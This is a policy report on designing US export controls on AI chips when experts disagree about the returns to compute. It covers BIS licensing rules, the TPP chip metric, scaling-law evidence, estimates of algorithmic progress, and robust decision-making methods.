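# Designing export controls on AI computing power when experts disagree about the returns to scale

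## How chip export controls work and which forecasts they rest on

An export control bars a product, technology or service from going to certain countries or users without a government licence. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the specialised chips that supply most of the world's *compute*, the processing power needed to train and run AI systems. China is the main target. The agency in charge is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses.

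Chip export controls cost American firms sales in a very large market and strain relations with China and with US allies. Much of the case for the controls rests on the forecast that more compute will keep producing much more capable AI. Experts disagree about that forecast, but the government still has to have some policy on chip sales.

### Why a government can control chips

A trained AI model is a file, and the method behind it is often published, so border officials can do little to control either. Chips are easier to control because they have to be manufactured and shipped, and very few firms can do any part of that work. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them with machines from a handful of suppliers. Five companies produce the vast majority of advanced chipmaking equipment, according to Chris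 McGuire, who worked on the controls at the National Security Council under President Biden and spoke in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* (2026). Three are American, one is Dutch and one is Japanese. Supply is most concentrated for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes them, and each costs over $100 million, according to Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025).

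The number of chips needed to train a leading model also helps enforcers. Training GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 chips, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, and a single leading model could need millions by 2030. Smuggling millions of chips is harder to hide than smuggling a few crates. But a Chinese company can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet, so no chips cross the Chinese border. Until November 2026, US rules left that route largely open.

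### Licences, and how US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

BIS keeps a list of controlled items, defined by technical specifications, and a separate Entity List of foreign companies that face extra restrictions. To send a controlled chip to China, an exporter applies for a licence. Officials from the Defense, Energy and State departments review the application alongside BIS, and disagreements can go through a series of committees and up to the president. BIS has 90 days to decide the application or escalate it, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

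The standard of review for license applications matters a great deal. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a license unless the applicant provides enough justification and evidence to persuade them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they start with no fixed answer. The standard also affects how many applications exporters submit. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it expected about 100 more applications a year. The government can therefore change the policy substantially without changing the list of controlled items, and it can do so quickly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from the usual duty to propose a rule and take comments first, and the 2026 revision took effect on the day it was published.

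Controls that applied only to goods leaving American ports would have little effect, since TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. The *foreign direct product rule* extends US licensing to items made abroad if the maker used certain US technology or software, or a plant whose major components derive from US technology. In 2020 the first Trump administration used the rule to cut off the telecoms firm Huawei from TSMC. In 2022, McGuire explained, officials applied the same logic to a whole country for certain types of chip. He considers it impossible to design American technology out of the advanced supply chain, but CSIS reports that Huawei is trying to do so. The legal reach of the controls therefore depends on chipmakers' reliance on American technology, which could weaken.

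### Measuring a chip

A rule about "advanced" chips needs a number. Since October 2023 the main one has been *total processing performance* (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Such a step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and neural networks consist largely of these steps. The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers going into the multiplication. Chips typically work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, and multiplying by bit length stops a maker from changing the score by quoting a different precision.

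Take Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of the period. Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, a technical note on processor speeds, works out its rate from the design: 528 specialised units, each performing 512 multiply-accumulate steps per clock cycle, at 1.83 billion cycles per second. That comes to about 495 trillion steps, or 989 trillion operations, per second on 16-bit numbers. The TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. (The specification sheet from NVIDIA gives 1,979 trillion operations, but that figure assumes the chip can skip calculations involving zeros. BIS counts only the rate without this shortcut.)

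The 2023 rule requires a licence for data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100's TPP is about three times that. The rule also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre is high enough. The 2026 revision added limits of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory speed. Chips below both limits still need a licence for China but can get case-by-case review, and the H100's specifications are comfortably below both. All these limits stay fixed as chips improve, though BIS officials told GAO that they plan to update the rules periodically.

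### The rules since October 2022

The controls have moved in both directions, as the timeline in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) and the later rules show:

- October 2022: BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China.
- October 2023: BIS adopts the TPP test and catches chips that Nvidia had modified to slip under the 2022 limits.
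- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more chipmaking equipment.
- January 2025: Bureau of Industry and Security issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme; the Trump administration drops it in May.
- April 2025: BIS requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, then that summer allows sales in return for 15% of the proceeds.
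- September 2025: BIS extends Entity List restrictions to companies that listed firms at least half own; in November Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspends the change for a year.
- January 2026: BIS moves Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to case-by-case review for China.
- November 2026: BIS requires licences for chips in data centres that give Chinese companies large-scale remote access, and formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule.

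The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards.

### The forecast behind the 2022 decision

A *scaling law* is a fitted curve that relates a model's prediction error to its size and to the compute and data used to train it. For a language model, prediction error means roughly how badly it guesses the next word in text it has not seen. In the usual form of the curve, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible part of the error by a roughly constant percentage, as long as the pattern lasts. The pattern is empirical and isn't guaranteed to continue. The curve also doesn't show how a lower error translates into useful abilities, let alone military ones. In policy debates, people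 often use the term more loosely to mean the expectation that larger training runs will make AI more capable.

Miller treats this expectation as central to the history of the controls. Washington had long tried to keep China's chip industry behind. By his account, it began constraining Chinese AI in particular in October 2022, because officials had been following the scaling laws and saw that, if these held, advanced AI would require advanced chips. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) quotes him calling the National Security Council's conclusion about chips and AI progress "the real cause" of the controls.

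The official reasons are broader. The 2023 rule cites weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance, and treats AI models as a means of improving all of them. A month before the first rule, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan announced that the United States would no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and would seek as large a lead as possible. A government can want that lead for reasons that have little to do with scaling laws.

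Still, McGuire's recollection supports Miller. He said the administration's theory was that the scaling laws would hold. Some colleagues were completely convinced of this, while he and others thought it only a strong possibility. Both groups believed the return on the policy was "very positive, no matter what". That is easy to see if compute matters a lot. A doubter would reject the claim that the controls are also worthwhile if compute matters less, and McGuire is defending a policy he helped to make.

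### The argument as a chain

Spelled out, the case for the controls has four links:

1. More compute produces more capable AI.
2. More capable AI brings a strategic advantage.
3. China cannot replace the missing chips in time.
4. The advantage is worth more than the controls cost.

Whether compute produces capability is a question about the *returns to compute*, meaning how much capability, or strategic advantage, each further multiplication of compute adds. Feith (2026), in Senate testimony supporting the controls, argued that frontier AI "increasingly rewards scale", because compute lets a developer train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems. Miller saw developers shifting effort in 2025 from training towards inference, the computation a model does when somebody uses it. He thought that if this continued, Chinese firms might keep building excellent models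 but struggle to serve them to many users. So someone can doubt the value of ever-larger training runs and still think compute matters a great deal. The best-known evidence against Feith's view comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 came close to a leading American one, though the company worked with chips that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market.

The step from capability to strategic advantage depends on a stronger version of the same forecast. Programmable Mutter's *America's plan to control global AI* describes a common belief in Washington and Silicon Valley that strong AI will help its owners build still stronger AI, so a short lead could become a lasting one. Without that feedback, a short lead may not matter much. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed McGuire and had supported the controls in 2022, put the Chinese lag at three to six months and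 suspected that how quickly firms and armies adopt AI would matter more. McGuire answered that no speed of adoption could make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. He expects the gap to widen as each new generation of models needs more chips. His expectation also rests on a forecast about the returns to compute, specifically how steeply compute requirements will rise.

Whether China can replace the chips depends on a different forecast, of what its factories can produce, and on how many chips it can smuggle or rent in the meantime. Feith put Nvidia's best chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's and said the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Production volume is less certain. Miller cited congressional testimony that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while CSIS projected 1.9 million over 2024 and 2025 together. The extra year in the CSIS projection isn't enough to explain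 so large a difference between the estimates.

The value of the controls depends on whether powerful AI arrives before China can build a replacement chip industry. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, an early-2025 brief from a law-and-economics centre, compares the two forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expected extremely powerful AI by 2026 or 2027, too soon for China to build that industry. If the important advances take ten years or more, China probably will have built one, and the controls will have given it a reason to hurry. A five-year delay to Chinese chipmaking could therefore be decisive on Amodei's timeline but nearly worthless on the longer one.

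Export controls also affect China's domestic chip supply, on which their effectiveness depends. Controls on finished chips send Chinese buyers to Huawei, while controls on chipmaking equipment make it harder for Huawei to supply them. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whose views the ICLE brief reports, therefore wants to drop the controls on chips and tighten those on equipment. His position makes sense for someone who expects advanced AI to take a long time to arrive and doesn't want China to have a strong chip industry by then.

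Whether the advantage outweighs the drawbacks depends on both forecasts. The controls do best if returns stay high and Chinese chipmaking continues to advance slowly. If returns are low and Chinese chipmaking advances quickly, the United States gives up a market, provokes retaliation and helps to create a competitor for little benefit. If returns are high but Chinese chipmaking advances quickly, the lead would be brief but possibly very valuable. If returns are low and Chinese chipmaking advances slowly, the controls would work as intended but achieve little of importance.

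### What a believer and a doubter could both accept

This report calls people who expect high returns to compute to continue "believers" and those who don't "doubters". Both sides can agree that the right chip policy depends on this forecast. Sullivan and Tal Feldman argued in January 2026 that it depends largely on whether AI is heading for superintelligence or a long plateau, and that if it is heading for superintelligence, Washington should tighten controls as far as it can enforce them. A month later, Brookings accepted that reasoning but reached the opposite conclusion, because it judged that scaling had hit a wall. Evidence from later in 2026 has made that judgement outdated. Policy still depends on a disputed forecast, though, because strong recent progress doesn't settle how long the returns will last or what a lead will be worth.

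Each side also fears a mistake that is hard to undo. Chips can't be taken back once they are sold, and McGuire pointed out that a later halt to exports would take years to have an effect. Doubters can reply that a Chinese chip industry, once it has customers and experience, won't disappear if Washington allows sales again. Renting out compute might be easier to reverse, since an American cloud provider could in principle cut off a Chinese customer overnight. But Mallaby objected that a provider has to know which customers are Chinese, and that some hide behind front companies.

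The existing rules do little to tie policy to forecasts. In January 2026, BIS attached conditions to H200 exports, including a cap on shipments to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States, assurances about American supply, customer screening and independent testing. None of these conditions depends on how much additional compute improves AI capability or how quickly Chinese chipmaking is catching up. The ICLE brief recommended flexible controls with clear metrics and regular reassessment, but it didn't specify the metrics, who should judge them, or what should happen when they change. The design question is whether a rule with thresholds, review dates and conditions for change set in advance could be acceptable both to people who expect returns to scale to stay high and to people who doubt it. The rule would have to be strict enough that the first group wouldn't regret it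 if returns stay high, and easy enough to loosen that the second group could accept it if returns fall.

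## What measurements and forecasts say about the returns to compute

People who disagree about whether AI gains are slowing are often answering different questions. Five of them matter for chip controls:

- Does more compute still reduce a model's prediction error?
- How much capability does a lower error bring?
- Does a more capable model give its owner a lasting strategic advantage?
- How much compute does it take to run models after training them?
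- How fast do methods that save compute spread from one developer to another?

A yes to one question about the returns to compute doesn't settle the next. For instance, OpenAI's prediction error fell quickly in 2026, but a government can't work out from that alone how long a lead over China would last.

### Prediction error is still falling

The usual scaling law has the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

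L is the prediction error, which researchers call *loss*. N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training data, and researchers estimate the other constants from experiments. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited N and D, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A developer who splits a compute budget C sensibly between model size and data gets roughly

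L = E + K × C^(−γ)

where K is another constant and γ (gamma) sets how steeply the error falls. Everything above E is *reducible error*. With γ = 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of it. With γ = 0.15, it removes about 29%.

Leading companies rarely publish their models' losses, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's figures back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The figures are for *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and are measured in log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that log-perplexity is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, then averaging the results.

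OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) in *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). A score of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%. An unreleased OpenAI model has reached 0.732, or about 48%, according to the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報) in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026).

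Most of that improvement is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

A scaling law wouldn't predict this result if compute had kept growing at a steady rate. Reducible error would shrink by the same percentage every year, so L would fall by less each year. Either compute grew faster, methods and data improved faster, or OpenAI fixed an earlier problem.

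In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) favours the last of these explanations. On this account, OpenAI failed for about two years to scale up its pretraining. Around March 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and scaled up quickly with computing power it already had. If gw is right, the recent pace is a one-time catch-up and probably won't last. But this explanation doesn't support the view that more compute has stopped producing gains, since it implies that OpenAI gained a lot from scale as soon as it could use it properly.

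The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, according to the Don't Worry About the Vase blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. It also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could shift the average without any change in ability, and recent models are trained more heavily on code. The worry about code looks like the weakest of these, because Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that the losses of models with downloadable weights on code, web text and miscellaneous material correlate strongly. Anthropic's loss has been falling too, according to the curve that its chief science officer, Kaplan, published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in reply to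 Pachocki's.

The bigger gap for chip policy is that OpenAI plotted loss against dates. Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute. Without that chart and an estimate of E, nobody outside the company can calculate γ. The figures are strong evidence that pretraining hasn't stalled, but they don't show how much of the gain came from chips.

### Capability depends on more than prediction error

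Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from *reinforcement learning*, a stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward success, so pretraining loss does not capture it.

Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress in capability happens without a fall in loss. The sample was 19 reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem in writing before answering), all with downloadable weights and released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many separate tests. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best models with downloadable weights improved by 13.3 points a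 year overall, so about half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35–75%) happened without any fall in loss. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models.

There is also a mismatch in the opposite direction, since the capability indexes have stayed on trend despite the sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's loss. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish site Techkoll, reports that METR offered a tentative explanation on 5 December, which is that models may differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Whatever the reason, it would be a mistake to cite METR's figure as evidence that AI is improving seven times as fast as before.

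The indexes do show an earlier and smaller acceleration. The top score on Epoch AI's index has grown about 90% faster since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. Epoch AI found a speed-up in three of the four measures it examined. The exception was based on WeirdML, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of task, so some of the acceleration in the other measures may reflect developers' choice of training tasks.

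Pachocki argues that pretraining loss matters by pointing to what OpenAI's models could do at particular levels of loss. Below about 0.8, they showed transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, 虎嗅网 reports. At about 0.76, they began solving open mathematical problems one after another. Pachocki expects that another such change may come between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.732 to those levels would take OpenAI about two and a half to four months at the 2026 pace, but one and a half to two and a half years at the earlier pace. Nobody knows what the new abilities would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

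Some of the evidence for diminishing returns comes from tests with a maximum score. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to results on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for AI models, and finds that each tenfold increase in compute raises the leading models' scores by only one or two percentage points. But the fitted curve levels off near 95%, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that level. A model that goes from 90% to 92% makes a fifth fewer mistakes, which could be a large improvement if the remaining questions are the hard ones.

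AI capability kept rising through early 2026. The top score on Epoch AI's index went from 147 in April 2025 to 155 in December and almost 159 the following March. In February 2026 Brookings wrote that scaling seemed to have hit a wall, with "no dramatic breakthroughs", and that the big language models were becoming hard to tell apart. It was wrong about the wall, though the impression had some basis, since OpenAI's pretraining loss had barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. METR's fitted line turns steeply downwards in the same month as the Brookings claim.

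By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove for more than 150 years. Brookings also argued that Chinese developers can build comparable coding models on Chinese chips. This claim concerns how far methods spread, and it could be true even if the plateau claim is false.

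### Whether a lead lasts

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) make the most developed case against a lasting advantage from compute, while accepting that scaling works. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, they argue that diminishing returns will make different developers' capabilities converge, so that even a company that can scale exponentially faster than its competitors will eventually have little advantage.

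The scaling formula shows why. Suppose a leader and a rival start with equal compute, and the leader's quadruples every year while the rival's doubles. After t years, the rival's reducible error has fallen to a fraction x = 2^(−γt) of its starting value, and the leader's has fallen to x². The gap between them is x − x², which starts at zero, grows until x is one half, and then shrinks towards zero, even though the leader's advantage in compute keeps growing.

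The gap in this example eventually shrinks, but it first grows for 1/γ years, which is almost seven years if γ is 0.15 and 20 years if γ is 0.05. Chip controls could therefore matter for a decade or more even if Gundlach and colleagues are right about the long run.

Their argument also depends on differences in loss being a fair guide to differences in capability, which they support with benchmark data and theoretical models. OpenAI's experience counts against this. The fall in loss from 0.80 to 0.76 is half the size of the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, yet it separated models with strong mathematical abilities from models that solved one open problem after another. A small gap could therefore matter a great deal at some levels of loss.

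People who expect a lasting lead usually rely on the feedback loop in which strong AI helps to build stronger AI. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way to model this with a ratio

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

*Algorithmic efficiency* improves when a given level of performance takes less compute. Once AI does the research, progress on a fixed stock of chips keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1.

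There is some evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. AI agents at OpenAI completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March 2026 and 46% in October. METR, which examined Anthropic from the inside, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as on the earlier trend. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR warns that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

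One challenge to the 80% figure bears directly on chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Counting that compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

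and in which the labour can be human or AI. Take a rival with equally good researchers and a tenth of the research compute. Under this equation its software would progress at only about 35% of the leader's speed. The rival would fall further behind each year unless it could copy the leader's methods. If Tadepalli is right, then, less of the acceleration comes from AI, but restricting chips does more to slow a competitor's research.

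The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. The rate of improvement roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and for Anthropic's in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. In that case each company has had a single jump, and there may be no loop to extrapolate.

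Researchers' own reports don't resolve the disagreement. In a July review, METR (2026) cites two estimates of the productivity gain, one of around four times from the document Anthropic published with its Mythos Preview model and another of around two, and advises caution about both. In a survey in the same Anthropic document, 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. The sample is very small, and replacing an entry-level researcher is a low bar compared with the scenarios that worry governments. Tests can also overstate a model's ability. METR found in March that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written code that passes a standard set of automated tests.

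Forecast dates have nevertheless moved closer. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of advances in AI research could begin as soon as 2027. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, so their forecast is open to the objections from Tadepalli and nostalgebraist.

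A simpler model in METR's *Notes*, which Thomas Kwa adapted from the AI Futures model in February, forecast that 99% of AI research would be automated in about 2032. Kwa made the forecast before most of this year's evidence appeared. The difference still matters for chip controls because it would give Chinese chipmakers about five more years to catch up.

### The compute needed to run models

A trained model does nothing until somebody runs it, and developers can buy better answers by letting a model think longer or try repeatedly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends the argument of Gundlach and colleagues to this use of compute. Performance on a given task tends to improve predictably over a substantial range and then level off. For repeated attempts, a common fit is

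log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^b

Here pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and a and b are both negative. The chance of success rises towards 100%, and each extra attempt adds less than the one before. The paper reports diminishing returns even on measures with no ceiling, such as chess-style Elo ratings and METR's *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. A rival with a smaller budget might therefore not do much worse on any single task.

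The number of chips matters more when a country has millions of tasks. If China has a tenth of the chips and its models are equally efficient, it can run a tenth as many copies at once for work such as writing software, searching for security flaws or doing AI research. This proportion holds however flat the curve is for any one task. Someone who accepts the whole convergence argument about model quality could therefore still support chip controls, provided the quantity of AI work matters strategically.

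Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most of the recent gains don't depend on spending ever more to run each model. Doubters have suspected that they do, in which case progress would have to stop when budgets run out. One reader proposed checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete.

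### How fast efficiency gains spread

Better methods let a developer do more with the chips it has. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast these methods improve. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that the gain was about four times a year. Gundlach and co-workers used the falling prices of open models to estimate a gain of about three times a year.

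Published methods spread freely between countries, and some of the best come from China. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum reply to a sceptical account of algorithmic progress, lists more than a dozen techniques from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. One divides a model into 256 specialised parts and uses only eight for each token. The reply criticises an experiment by Gundlach for testing six older techniques but none of those it lists.

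Companies can also find ways to save a lot of compute without having many chips. The American startup Magic announced in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, for around $0.5 million. A Chinese company short of chips might be able to do the same, and it would have a strong incentive to try.

How easily other developers can copy an improvement may depend on what kind it is. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public training recipe and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency and better recipes for a 3.7-fold gain. Anyone can download these collections, but the leading companies' private data could be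 much harder to copy than an idea in a paper.

Multiplying Patel and Han's two figures gives about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year, well below the other estimates. One possible reason is that Patel and Han worked at small scale, and many improvements are *scale-dependent*, meaning they help more as training runs grow. In an example Davidson invented, a new design is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25.

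Estimates of algorithmic progress can be too high when the gain from new methods depends on the scale at which they are used. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations in 2026 and calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it. Its methods appear to have become about 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company tried the new methods at its 2025 scale of 10^25 operations, it might find that the old ones needed only 2.5 × 10^25 to match them, a gain of 2.5 times. The rest of the apparent gain came from having more chips. Davidson thinks the error is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before their compute has grown much.

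Davidson asks whether AI progress could take off on a fixed stock of chips, but the same effect matters between countries. A rival with less compute gets less out of the same idea, even if it can read every paper. In Davidson's invented example, the benefit of the new design is multiplied by about 1.3 for each tenfold increase in compute. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips would then have about one thirteenth of the leader's *effective compute*, meaning chips multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that run on them.

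### What a tenfold handicap costs

Suppose that a leader's effective compute grows by a factor g every year and that controls hold a rival to 1/k of it. The rival reaches the leader's present level when its own compute has grown k-fold. That happens after a lag of T years, where g^T = k, so

T = ln k / ln g

The same handicap also leaves the rival with more error at any given moment. Its reducible error is k^γ times the leader's.

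| Rival's handicap (k) | Lag if g = 2 | Lag if g = 4 | Extra reducible error if γ = 0.05 | Extra reducible error if γ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 years | 0.8 years | 6% | 18% |
| 10 | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 12% | 41% |
| 30 | 4.9 years | 2.5 years | 19% | 67% |

"Gains are slowing" is a poor guide to policy because it can mean two different things. If it means that effective compute is growing more slowly, a tenfold handicap keeps the rival behind for longer. The lag is 3.3 years if effective compute doubles each year, but only 1.7 years if it quadruples. If it means that each increase in compute improves capability less, the lag stays the same but the rival misses less progress during it. Slower growth in compute is therefore a mistaken reason for doubters to favor looser controls, since it lengthens the lag. Believers who point to a long lag still have to show that the leader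 can do something important with the time.

The calculation assumes that both sides get new methods at the same time. Suppose the rival instead gets each new method a year late, and that g = 4 because chips and methods each contribute a factor of two every year. The rival's handicap then rises from 10 to 20, and its lag from 1.7 years to 2.2. Secrecy and security at AI companies can therefore add to what chip controls achieve.

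Faster algorithmic progress can make the controls either less or more valuable. It makes them less valuable if the aim is to keep China from reaching some fixed level of capability, such as the ability to find serious flaws in most software. Suppose that level currently takes ten times the compute that Chinese developers can get. If new methods spread freely, those developers will reach it without more chips in about two years if methods improve threefold a year, or in one year if they improve tenfold.

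But better methods also increase what each chip can do, so China loses more with each chip it doesn't get. The rival's share of effective compute stays at one tenth however fast methods improve, and it falls below that if the improvements are secret or scale-dependent, or if finding them takes large experiments. The lag in years gets shorter, but each year also covers more progress. Fast algorithmic progress can therefore make controls more valuable for preserving a relative lead, even as it makes them less effective at keeping a particular capability out of reach.

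## Methods for choosing a policy when forecasts conflict

Measurements don't settle how steep the returns to compute will be in five years, or how soon China will be able to replace American chips. Officials still have to choose a policy. The textbook approach is to maximise *expected value*. An analyst lists the possible futures, gives each one a probability, scores every policy in every future, and picks the policy with the highest average score:

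expected value of policy i = Σ p(j) × u(i, j)

Here p(j) is the probability of future j, u(i, j) is the score of policy i in that future, and Σ is the sum over all futures.

This works well when people agree on the probabilities. When they don't, specialists speak of *deep uncertainty*. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) defines this as a situation in which experts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, how the system works, how likely different outcomes are, or how much each outcome matters. People in the chip debate disagree about all three: whether AI research can become self-reinforcing, whether AI will automate that research in 2027 or 2032, and how many lost sales a year's lead is worth.

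Confident forecasts can go badly wrong even on familiar subjects. Most traffic forecasts made before the Channel Tunnel opened in 1994 left out competition from low-cost airlines and price changes by ferry companies. Twenty years later, the tunnel still hadn't carried the predicted number of passengers, as Marchau and colleagues recount. Steven Popper, an economist at RAND, thinks prediction tends to fail when governments need it most, which is when they face many options, complex systems and uncertainties that are hard to express as probabilities (*Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, 2022). A policy that rests on one forecast is also easy to attack, because an opponent only has to cast doubt on the forecast.

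### Robust Decision Making

Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed *Robust Decision Making* as an alternative. An analyst who maximises expected value needs agreement on the assumptions before recommending anything. Lempert's method starts from a proposed policy and looks for the futures in which it would fail. People with different forecasts can then discuss how to fix the policy without first agreeing on which forecast is right. The steps are:

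1. Officials and analysts list their goals, the available policies and the uncertain factors, and build a model that connects them.
2. Analysts run the model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions and record how each policy does.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate success from failure.
4. They compare the policies under those conditions and show officials the trade-offs.
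5. They redesign the weak policies, often by adding rules for changing course, and test them again.

The search in step 3 is called *scenario discovery*. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes an example from California, where planners had 24 strategies for supplying water and a model with 16 uncertain inputs. They ran the model on 500 combinations of those inputs and counted the main strategy as a failure wherever another strategy beat it by more than a set cost. An algorithm then found two groups of futures that contained 75% of the failures. Three of the 16 inputs were enough to describe both groups, but this simplification made the groups less precise, and nearly 40% of the futures in them weren't failures.

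A similar study of chip controls might show that a ban fails mainly when returns to scale are flat and Huawei expands quickly, and that a dozen other disputed factors hardly matter. Officials would then know which disputes to focus on.

Analysts often measure failure by *regret*, the difference between a policy's score in some future and the best score that any available policy would have achieved there:

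regret of policy i in future j = (best score in future j) − u(i, j)

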